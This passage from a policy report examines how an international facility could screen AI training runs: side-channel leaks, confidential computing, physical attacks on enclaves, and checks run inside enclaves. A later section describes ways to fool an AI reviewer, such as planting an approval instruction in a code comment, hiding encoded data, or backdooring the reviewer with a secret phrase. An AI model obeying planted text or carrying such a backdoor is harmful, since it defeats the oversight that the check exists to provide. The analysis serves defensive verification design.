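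Attackers have learned more from power readings. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that identified model families and variants from the power traces of chips, including some in the cloud. Another survey, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), reports that a power trace can show where one layer of a network ends and the next begins, and that statistical analysis of power readings can recover weights. Gargiulo and Kulp, whose own probe is meant for inspectors, note that others have used physical signals to reconstruct text that users typed. Copying all 100 billion of the firm's weights this way would be far harder than identifying its model's architecture, so the architecture is probably the more realistic loss.

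Network records also reveal a secret about how the firm has divided its model among chips, because the pattern of traffic between chips depends on that division. Heim and colleagues count this pattern among the signs of large-scale training. The pattern also reflects engineering knowledge of the kind that Ding took from Google.

Even a slow power meter can reveal the firm's batch size to a rival who also has the summary. Suppose the power rises and falls once a second during the firm's run, with each cycle marking one training step. Over 14 days that makes about 1.2 million steps. Dividing the 80 billion tokens by this number gives a batch size of about 66,000 tokens per step. Batch size affects how well training works, and developers often keep it secret.

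The facility could reduce these leaks by recording only as often as its detector requires, deleting the traces after the run and showing reviewers only whether the records match the declaration. Two readings a second are too few to identify a network's layers, but they may also be too few to catch training hidden in small updates, which Gargiulo and Kulp detected with much faster sampling. Readings at this rate still show the training cycle, and the facility can't blur it without disabling the building-wide detector, which tracks that cycle.

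## Confidential computing and the operator who holds the hardware

Summary review and usage records leave the applicant's files readable on the facility's machines. Even if no reviewer opens them, an administrator could copy the applicant's model weights from memory while the chips are using them. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

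In confidential computing, the hardware sets up an enclave, a protected area in which a program can use decrypted files while the chip shuts out everything else, including the operating system and the people who administer it. The firm can check remotely which program the enclave is running before it hands over the key to its files.

### From encrypted weights to encrypted results

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out the steps for running a finished model, and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a commercial version. A training run like the firm's would go through much the same steps:

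1. The firm encrypts its weights, data and training code at its own offices and sends the encrypted files to the facility. The key stays on a server that the firm controls.
2. Each machine at the facility starts in protected mode. The main processor creates an enclave with encrypted memory, and the AI chips turn off their debugging functions.
3. As software loads into the enclave, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, called a measurement, and signs it. This signed statement is the attestation. It also contains a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
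4. The firm's server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it expects.
5. If both are correct, the server encrypts the firm's decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave can open the message.
6. The enclave decrypts the files, and the run proceeds.
7. The enclave encrypts the checkpoints and the finished weights before they leave, and the firm decrypts them at home.

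The firm's 100 chips would occupy 13 eight-chip machines, and each machine would have to pass attestation before it received the key.

The most convenient key server is the cloud company's own key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone who takes over the customer's administrator account can edit the service's rules and release the key to themselves. A server on the firm's premises avoids this, though the firm then has to build and defend it. The firm could also keep the server offline except when a run starts, but it would have to reconnect the server whenever a machine crashed and restarted, which is likely in two weeks of training.

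The firm and the facility must both be able to inspect the program that the hardware measures, since the firm wants to know that the program won't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and whose source code all parties can read. Each party compiles the loader and compares the results. Huawei's products kept failing this same test at Banbury, but a small loader written for this purpose should pass much more easily than a telephone network's software.

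The weights are not encrypted at every point on their way through the facility.

| Where the weights are | Are they encrypted? |
|---|---|
| In storage, and on the network into the facility | Yes, with the firm's key |
| In the machine's main memory | Yes, with a key that the operator never has |
| Between the processor and an AI chip | Yes |
| Between AI chips in one machine | Yes, on Nvidia's Blackwell generation |
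| On the network between machines | Only if the firm's software encrypts the traffic |
| Inside the chips, and in an AI chip's own memory | No, but the hardware blocks access from outside |

### Trusting the chip maker

The firm never sees the machine that will hold its model, so it has to decide whether to trust the signatures in a file. An Intel or AMD processor signs a report on the enclave and the software in it, and the Nvidia chip signs a separate report on itself. The firm can trace each signature to a master key that belongs to the chip's manufacturer. In Nvidia's design, online services run by Nvidia and Intel can do part of the checking.

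A firm that relies on a valid signature is therefore trusting the manufacturer to have kept its master key secret, built the chip as described, and left no way around the protection. Even honest manufacturers make mistakes. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used a weak method to check signatures on microcode, the lowest level of instructions in a chip, so someone could load malicious microcode underneath an enclave. The timeline also lists several attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves from 2023 and 2024, including one that extracted model weights.

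Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely on the enclave in another company's processor to isolate memory and verify code, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states. A flaw in an Intel processor can therefore expose weights on an Nvidia chip even if the Nvidia chip has none.

Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on network links between sites, so that a spy would have to defeat both. This doesn't work for a training chip, because it has to process the weights in decrypted form. Two rival states could each insist on chips from their own manufacturers, but each would then have to trust the other's chips whenever its own applicants used them. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and the US government might order them to help it.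 There is also no neutral standard for testing the chips. In *American AI Exports Program Comments*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, Jang (2025) wrote that no international standard covered confidential computing on AI chips. China's national framework, in force since August 2025, doesn't cover it either.

### Which chips support it, and at what cost

Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip of its kind to offer confidential computing. The feature shipped in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024, according to Jang. Nvidia later extended a protected mode to whole machines with eight H100s. The Blackwell generation and the newest, Rubin, also support confidential computing.

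Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims that confidential computing keeps 98% of normal performance, but outside measurements vary widely. For *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three language models on single H100 and H200 chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for a Mozilla subsidiary, rented one H100 in Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used a machine with eight B200s and changed only whether the protection was on. None of these groups makes chips, but the employers of Asad and Grunseid and of some of Zhu's group sell confidential AI services.

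| Measured by | Task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Generating text on one H100 or H200 | Under 7% for most queries; close to zero for the largest model |
| Wang and colleagues | Generating text on one H100, with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | The unprotected chip handled 11% to 21% more work |
| Asad and Grunseid | Generating text on one to eight B200s, with well-tuned software | Up to about 3% |
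| Asad and Grunseid | Generating text on one B200, with standard software | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, in 16-bit arithmetic | Each step took 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training the same model in 8-bit arithmetic | Each step took 24% longer |

The figures differ so much because the slowdown comes from encrypting everything that moves between chips, while the arithmetic itself is barely affected. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a newer Blackwell chip, the B300, multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its usual speed. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to a B200 took about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, this made the protected chip 2.4 times slower. When they bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%.

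Bundling doesn't help with the training penalty, because the AI chips constantly exchange data during training and the hardware has to encrypt all of it. If the 13% figure held for the firm's run, the run would take almost 16 days instead of 14. The firm would pay for about 4,400 more chip-hours to perform the same number of operations.

However, that figure comes from a single machine and the firm needs 13. Normally an AI chip can send data straight to the network. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each chip. They did not measure the effect on training, but a rough estimate is possible. After every training step, the machines have to average their updates. If the eight chips in a machine divide the model equally, each one handles 25 GB of updates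 and, with the usual method, sends about twice that amount:

50 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 5 seconds per step.

The delay matters more when batches are smaller. With 4 million tokens per step, each step takes the firm's chips a minute, and the delay adds about 8%. With 66,000 tokens per step, each step takes one second, and the delay would make the run several times longer. The delay could shrink once hardware can encrypt this traffic directly, but Tinfoil (2026), another company that sells confidential AI, writes that software such as the Linux kernel doesn't yet support this method.

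The firm could avoid most of the problem by using fewer, faster chips. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack joins 72 AI chips and 36 processors in one protected domain. In the 16-bit test, each of Asad and Grunseid's B200s performed 5.5 × 10^14 operations per second with the protection on. At that speed, 72 chips would match the firm's 100 H100s, and Rubin chips should be faster. But a training run from scratch at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations would take a rack of that speed more than nine months. Developers would want to spread such a run over many racks, and there appear to be no independent measurements of protected training on that scale.

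### What the facility can no longer judge

The protection that stops an administrator from stealing the firm's model also stops a reviewer from examining it. Nvidia acknowledges part of this problem by listing the operator among the parties who need assurance, since an operator can't be sure that a customer's workload is harmless. But Nvidia means code that attacks the host machine, and a workload at a screening facility could break the treaty without doing that.

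Attestation identifies the program in the enclave but doesn't show whether the rules permit what the program will do. If the measured program is a general-purpose loader, the attestation is the same whether the loader then decrypts code for diagnosing machine faults or for designing viruses. The facility could require the hardware to measure the training code as well, but the resulting fingerprint is useful only for comparison with code that somebody has already read.

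Protected mode also removes some usage records, because Nvidia disables detailed profiling in it so that nobody can use it to spy on the workload. A facility that planned to monitor the chips' built-in counters, as Rahman and Tajdari did, might not be able to read all nine. A probe around the power cable would still work, and could still leak details of the firm's model, because encryption doesn't hide how much electricity a chip draws. Inspectors would need new reference recordings, since Asad and Grunseid found that chips draw less power when encryption makes them wait.

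The facility can still stop a run, because confidential computing doesn't prevent an operator from switching off the machine. But the facility lacks evidence for deciding when to stop one, and reviewers would again have to rely on the applicant's summary.

One remedy is to encrypt only part of the workload. The firm could let reviewers read its training code in a secure room and keep its weights and data encrypted. Attestation would then show both the reviewers and rival governments that the enclave was running the code the reviewers had read. The firm would give up the secrecy of its algorithms to protect its finished model. The facility would need a screening program inside the enclave to judge the data and weights as well.

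### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Confidential computing is meant to protect customers from the operator, mainly against software attacks. Keysight, a maker of test equipment, notes in its *Security Highlight* (2025) that manufacturers' threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of university researchers showed how much this exclusion matters by attaching small, cheap devices to the connection between a server's processor and its memory.

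| Attack | Researchers | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Under €50 | Extracted protected data from servers with Intel and AMD processors |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Up to $1,000 | Broke an older type of Intel enclave |
| TEE.fail | Mostly the WireTap group | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves |

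Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. It is also the worst of the three for the firm, because the stolen keys included some of those that sign attestations. The researchers took them from fully updated machines that the manufacturers still listed as trustworthy, according to The Hacker News (2025). With such a key, an operator could sign a false statement for a machine that had no protection. The firm's server would accept the signature and send the key that decrypts the weights.

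The attack also affects Nvidia's chips, although the researchers did not tamper with them. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as explaining that Nvidia's protection depends on the processor's enclave, so a false attestation from the processor also breaks the AI chip's attestation. The researchers showed that an attacker could run AI workloads without any of the protection that the attestation is supposed to guarantee.

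Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system. That would be a serious obstacle for a burglar, but the facility's operator already controls the operating system and sends technicians to the machines every day. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM could be carried out through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that it leaves no trace. Its researchers add that the weakness is hard to repair because it lies in the hardware. Intel and AMD had responded to an earlier attack by the same team with software fixes.

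This time the manufacturers offered no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. This position is reasonable for most cloud customers, who worry about hackers and dishonest remote administrators and can expect a large cloud company to guard its buildings, but it is much less reassuring to a customer who suspects the building's owner.

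The enclaves now on sale do not protect weights from local operators or states with physical access, although some descriptions of the technology suggest otherwise. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide from the American research institute RAND, repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Jang told the Department of Commerce in December 2025, six weeks after TEE.fail, that the technology could protect weights even from local operators or states with physical access.

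The price of the equipment would hardly deter a thief when the weights might be worth millions of dollars. The thief's main difficulty is getting a few undisturbed minutes at the right machine, so the building and its staff have to provide the protection that the chip lacks.

### Guarding the machine

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual standard for such protection. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from opportunistic criminals at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. For levels 4 and 5 it strongly recommends confidential computing, with conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise: the enclave must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must originate in the enclave and stay there, and people must audit and sign all the code that runs inside. By Intel's and AMD's own account, their processors do not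 meet the first condition. The second would rule out the key server at the firm's offices.

Thiergart and colleagues work out level 5 in more detail for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want tamper protection around the chips and memory that hold decrypted weights, shielded racks that block stray signals, and components inspected for counterfeits and tampering. They also require companies to vet staff closely and apply a two-person rule in the most sensitive areas.

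If an enclosure only showed signs of tampering, the firm would learn of a theft too late, because it can't recall stolen weights. The enclosure would have to respond to tampering, like the devices banks use to store payment keys, which erase their contents if somebody opens the case. Building such a case around an eight-chip server is harder, because the server needs powerful cooling and regular repairs. If a technician opened the case by mistake, the firm would have to restart the server and might lose some hours of training.

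A two-person rule helps only if the two people are unlikely to collude. Suppose a spy agency has a 1 in 20 chance of recruiting any one technician. If the recruitments are independent, its chance of recruiting both members of a pair is 1 in 400. If both already answer to the same government, the second person adds no protection. A company that guards its own models can treat its staff as loyal until something suggests otherwise. An international facility could instead pair technicians from rival states, and let an applicant's government send someone to watch repairs on the machines that hold the applicant's model. No technician could then work alone at any hour, so the facility would need many more of them.

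Inspectors could also open machines at random to look for hidden devices. If the operator had tampered with one of the firm's 13 machines and inspectors opened three, they would have a 23% chance of opening the right one. A thief may need only one machine, because the memory of its eight H100s can hold a complete copy of the firm's weights. Inspection works best against devices that stay in place and would do little against one attached for only a few minutes.

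The facility can also physically limit how fast data leaves the area that holds the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, so that a theft fails even if every other protection has failed. At one megabit per second, the firm's weights would take more than 18 days to leave, which is longer than the run. The finished model would leave on an encrypted disk, which guards from several states could escort to the door. But a key is only a few dozen bytes, so a thief could still send one out quickly and use it to decrypt any copy of the firm's encrypted files that he obtains elsewhere. The rule that keys must never leave the enclave therefore matters as much as the limit on traffic.

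RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for an entire purpose-built, level 5 facility that runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Mathematical proofs would establish that the most critical components behave as specified. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such a centre today, and recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes.

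RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Fixed software is a particular problem for training, because every applicant brings new code and may have to change it during the run. The design is much better suited to the part of screening that tests what a trained model can do. Reviewers would run the same approved tests on one finished model after another, so the testing software could stay fixed for months.

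All these measures protect files better than ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to the report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define five similar levels for algorithms and list 44 ways to steal them. They warn that some of the countermeasures might need government support and years of preparation.

### Would it stop a state?

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI data centre can withstand a determined state, let alone one with agents working inside the centre. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private organisation can vet its staff well enough without government help. They warn that current chips have no defence against a program that combines permitted operations to leak data. Two possible solutions are a research design that removes the need to trust the main processor, and restricting programs to operations that have been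 verified in combination. Manufacturers need years to add security features to a chip, so a facility that wants better hardware would have to request it long before opening.

Tampering before delivery is even harder to rule out. A state that altered a processor at the factory or in transit would not need access to the machine room, and the chip might still sign correct attestations. Buying chips at random from commercial stock would make it harder to target the facility, much as inspectors prefer to pick a reference warhead from a deployed missile. It would not protect against a change the manufacturer had made to every chip.

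There are few established rules to build on. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards for data centres were not designed for AI training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first draft of its threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, only in July 2026.

The firm would have to compare these risks with those it already runs. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centres nor AI developers could stop a state from stealing weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reaches a similar view of the data centres now under construction. A small firm with ordinary security might therefore find its model safer from hackers and criminals in an international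 facility with enclaves, escorts and slow outgoing links. A leading developer has more to lose by moving, because a foreign state that would have to get someone past the guards at the developer's own building may have helped to hire the guards at the facility.

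## Running agreed checks inside an enclave

An enclave hides a workload from reviewers as well as thieves, so a facility that relied on enclaves alone would approve runs it could not judge. One remedy is for the applicant and the facility to approve a checking program that reads the decrypted workload inside the enclave and releases only an agreed result. This check works like a blinded spectrometer, but it can examine code, training data and weights.

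*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle with an old puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance. They could start an enclave containing a program that accepts two numbers, names the owner of the larger one, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would check the attestation before sending a number.

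### From approval to result

For the firm with the 100-billion-parameter model, a check before the run would go through five steps:

1. **Approval.** The firm and the facility read the checking program's source code, compile it and record its fingerprint. The firm makes sure that the program can't send files out, and the facility makes sure that it applies the rules. They also agree on the possible results and who receives them.
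2. **Loading.** The facility loads the program into an enclave. The firm delivers its code, data and starting weights in encrypted form.
3. **Attestation.** The hardware signs the fingerprint of the loaded program. Each side supplies a fresh random number that the signed statement must contain, so nobody can reuse an old statement. If the fingerprint is right, the firm sends its key.
4. **Execution.** The program decrypts the files, examines them and computes a commitment to each one.
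5. **Release.** The enclave signs the result together with the commitments and the program's fingerprint, then erases its memory.

The facility starts the training run only if the files match those commitments. Otherwise the firm could have one workload checked and run another.

Either side may want to hide part of its code from the other. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting the hidden part call only functions on an approved list, such as those that add or multiply arrays of numbers. None of these functions can open a network connection, and software confirms that the hidden code uses nothing else. The other side then knows, without reading the code, that the code can't smuggle out its files.

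### Whom each side has to trust

The usual argument for enclaves is weaker at a screening facility, where the operator of the machines also wants to know what the workload does. The argument is that a theft would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, and that they have little reason to. The physical attacks of 2025 suggest that a screening facility's operator might not need the chip maker's help. The firm therefore still depends on guards, sealed enclosures and slow outgoing links.

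The facility has to trust the checking program's judgement, and attestation can't replace a review of the program's code, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The facility must also treat the firm's files as hostile, since a malformed file could crash the checking program or make it report an approval. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run untrusted code in a sandbox within the enclave for this reason.

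Rival governments can each compile the program from the same public source, and a substitution is exposed if even one honest government gets a different fingerprint. They could also ask the facility to repeat the check on another manufacturer's chips, so that each government can rely on the signature it prefers. Schnabl and colleagues note that using more enclaves makes the result more credible, but that a single broken one can leak the files. If the firm had its workload checked on both American and Chinese chips, a flaw in either could expose its model.

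### What the trials have tested

Organisations have begun to try running agreed checks inside enclaves on finished AI models, but the trials so far have been small. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran a test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They rented an Nvidia H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for a secret one. The institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. Each side also published a mock version of its file, so a researcher could write the test code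 without seeing the real files. Both sides then approved the code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the exercise as successful because a government body and a company had jointly controlled every computation.

Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test fell short of its main goal because nobody had a real secret at stake.

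Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that publishes its signed results in a public log. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The prototype was slow and expensive because the Amazon enclaves they used worked only with ordinary processors.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
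|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Machine at the same hourly price, 8 cores, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| Nvidia L40S AI chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues give the second ratio as 21.7, but that matches the cost of a processor without an enclave relative to the AI chip. They expect enclaves on AI chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and Zhu's and Wang's groups have already measured far lower overhead on the H100. The compressed model also answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly than the original (51.4% compared with 58.9%), so checking a compressed copy can give misleading results about the model that people will use.

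Some evaluators want to look inside a model as well as question it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that this can uncover risks that a model's answers don't show. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "glass-box" design. Evaluators work through a standard interface that shows them signals from inside the model without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit limits what they can take away. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

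Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, used Tinfoil's platform to measure the slowdown for a design of this kind. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results on Tinfoil's behalf in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. On eight H200 chips, protection slowed a model with about 744 billion parameters by about 7% in ordinary use and by about 33% while the evaluators' tools were recording its internal values. The slowdown was larger with the tools because they prevent the bundling of commands that otherwise keeps it small.

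That comparison leaves out the time the tools add. A second model, for which the penalty was 38%, took 0.445 seconds with neither tools nor protection, 1.567 seconds with the tools alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. An evaluator who looks inside a protected model may therefore wait almost five times as long as an ordinary user, mostly because of the tools.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the industry group MLCommons, which had never shown them to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute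 ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

The trial ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Trask, Messing and colleagues report no scores, and the overhead figure they give, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia. Wang's group measured a higher overhead on an H100 in the same cloud.

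They acknowledge that some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions, because rewriting the software with only open components was too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and that Google's own service signs the attestation. Google therefore owned the model, operated the machine and attested to what the machine was running. A compute facility should have someone else do at least the attestation.

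### Judging a workload nobody has seen

All these trials examined a finished model, using questions or measurements the evaluators had chosen beforehand. Baker and colleagues also assume that a set of tests already exists when they describe how to verify an agreement. Such tests help with the last of the reviewers' four questions, what the trained model will be able to do, because the facility could run them on the firm's checkpoints. Before the run, however, there is no trained model to test, and the reviewer has to judge code and data that nobody outside the firm has seen.

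The list of approved functions can establish where the data may go but not what the model will learn, because training a model on data about gearboxes uses the same multiplications as training it on data about viruses.

A fixed program could still read the model's size, count the tokens in the data and confirm the declared total of 4.8 × 10^22 operations. Deceptive code might defeat a calculation made before training, so a second program could stay in the enclave during the run, count the steps and stop it at the limit. A program could also run the test for random starting weights and search the training data for a hidden model.

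The facility could use the same fixed programs for every applicant. This would avoid the main delay in the trials, where Trask, Messing and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. But every government involved must approve a shared program, and a government that disliked a new rule could hold up the program that enforces it.

No fixed program can tell whether 50 billion tokens of repair records are repair records. Such a program can search for known dangerous passages, but it would miss a paraphrase. People could recognise a paraphrase but couldn't read fast enough. The firm's 80 billion tokens are about 60 billion words, which would take one person about 2,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

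### An AI model as the sealed reviewer

An AI model can read at that scale. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party between people who won't share their secrets. The proposal requires limits on what goes in and out, explicit control over where information flows, and no memory from one case to the next. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops the idea with models running in enclaves.

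The cost would be acceptable. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token, a third of what training takes. A reviewer model with 8 billion parameters would read the firm's data once with

2 × 8 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^10 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 operations,

or about 3% of the training run. A reviewer as large as the firm's own model would add a third.

Accuracy is the greater worry, and there appear to be no published error rates for an AI model that screens training workloads. If 5 of the facility's 500 applications a year were forbidden, and the reviewer caught 90% of those and wrongly refused 5% of the rest, it would refuse about 29 workloads, about 25 of them honest. A refusal would therefore have to lead to a closer look instead of a penalty. There would also be a 41% chance that at least one of the five forbidden runs got through.

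An applicant can also try to fool the reviewing model. The crudest way is to put an instruction to approve the workload in a code comment or training document, since language models still sometimes obey text they should only be reading. A subtler applicant could encode the dangerous documents and hide the decoder in the training code, so the reviewer should read the data in the form in which it enters training. An applicant could also spread a forbidden procedure over thousands of documents, none of which looks dangerous alone. The reviewer might miss the procedure because it can read only a small part of 80 billion tokens at once.

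All these tricks work better with practice. If the firm must be given a copy of the reviewer to approve it, the firm can privately test disguised workloads until one passes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) addresses a similar problem for public grants with a design that lets outsiders audit the evaluation while the model stays hidden. The facility could likewise publish only a fingerprint of its reviewer's weights. The firm could still accept the reviewer, because the software that runs the model would be open and would reduce the model's output to a yes or a no. Malicious weights could then cause an unfair refusal, but could hardly leak the firm's secrets.

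Rival governments would find hidden weights harder to accept. They would worry that whoever trained the reviewer had planted a backdoor that approves any workload containing a secret phrase, and Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that testing can miss such a backdoor. Two governments could each supply a reviewer and require both to approve a workload. If each reviewer wrongly refused 5% of permitted workloads, independently of the other, the pair would refuse almost 10%. A forbidden workload would have to get past both, but models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

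Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that a mutually trusted AI system would be very useful for verification, but only if AI technology developed favourably. For now, an AI reviewer seems better suited to choosing which workloads people should examine than to approving runs by itself.

### How much a result gives away

A check's result can leak secrets too. A check with *n* possible results reveals at most log₂ *n* bits each time it runs. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each doubling of the number of possible results raises the limit by one bit.

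| What comes out of the enclave | Possible results | Maximum leak |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused | 2 | 1 bit |
| Approved, or refused for one of 15 listed reasons | 16 | 4 bits |
| A score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| The number of one line in a 10,000-line program | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 500 words of free text, about 3,000 characters | 256^3,000 | 24,000 bits |

The firm's weights take up 1.6 × 10^12 bits, so even a malicious checker that ran 500 times a year and leaked one bit each time would take about 3 billion years to copy them. Smaller secrets are more exposed. An encryption key is often 256 bits, so 256 yes-or-no answers could reveal it. The free text could carry about 75 lines of code, which may be an entire new training method.

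An honest checker would normally reveal much less than the limit. But even one bit can matter if it concerns something sensitive. The limit is also an average over the possible results, so a rare result can reveal more. If the facility refuses only one workload in 20, a refusal can make a rival's guess about the firm's plans up to 20 times more likely to be right. An approval would tell the rival little, because the rival already expected it.

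The limit also applies to each check separately, so ten checks can reveal ten bits. The two sides have to agree on the questions and the number of checks in advance, for the same reason that the plutonium detectors needed fixed limits.

The timing of an answer can also carry information. A malicious program that could answer at any second within 17 minutes would have about 1,000 moments to choose from, so it could send 10 bits on top of its yes or no. Releasing every result at a set time would prevent this. Timing is harder to control inside a large cluster, and the report on the 2024 test warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal proprietary information about a model.

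The trials release very different amounts of information. Schnabl and colleagues release a single combined score for each test. AVERI's staff read Gemini's full answers, which reveal a good deal about a model, though any paying customer can collect similar answers. Glass-box evaluation releases the most. If one layer of a model produces 8,000 internal values of 16 bits for each token, a recording of that layer for a single token holds 128,000 bits, five times as much as the page of free text. The controlled exit in the ICML proposal would therefore have to control a large amount of data.

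### Explaining a refusal

A firm whose workload fails will want to know why. It already knows its own secrets, so the enclave could give it a long explanation, encrypted so that only the firm can read it, without revealing anything to a rival. The risk is to the facility, because a dishonest applicant could use the explanation to learn how to pass next time. If the reviewer compares data with a secret list of dangerous research, an applicant could submit a thousand guesses and find out which ones are on the list. The facility also couldn't read the encrypted text to check that it contained nothing else, such as fragments of another applicant's code. Starting a fresh enclave for every workload would prevent that kind of leak, because the reviewer would have no other applicant's files to quote.

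The facility could explain a rejection in more detail when the rule is public than when it is secret. If the run exceeded the limit on operations, the facility could give the firm the full calculation. If the data resembled something on the secret list, the firm might get only a code number for the reason, and an honest firm would have to guess which of its repair records had triggered the match. The firm could then ask for a second check by a different model, or let a human reviewer read the suspicious passages, which would reveal a few pages instead of the whole dataset.

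An outside auditor, such as a rival government, can be given much less information, because every extra bit may reveal one of the firm's secrets. It could see the signed record, which contains the checking program's fingerprint, the commitments to the files and the result. From these it could confirm that the agreed program examined the files that later ran, but not that the verdict was right. Giving it a written justification for the verdict would again allow the 24,000-bit leak.

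Auditors could instead test the checker on their own permitted and forbidden workloads, which would contain no applicant's secrets. If they submitted 60 forbidden workloads and the checker caught every one, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar workloads. That estimate would not apply to forbidden workloads that an applicant had disguised in a new way.

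## Cryptographic proofs and spot re-runs

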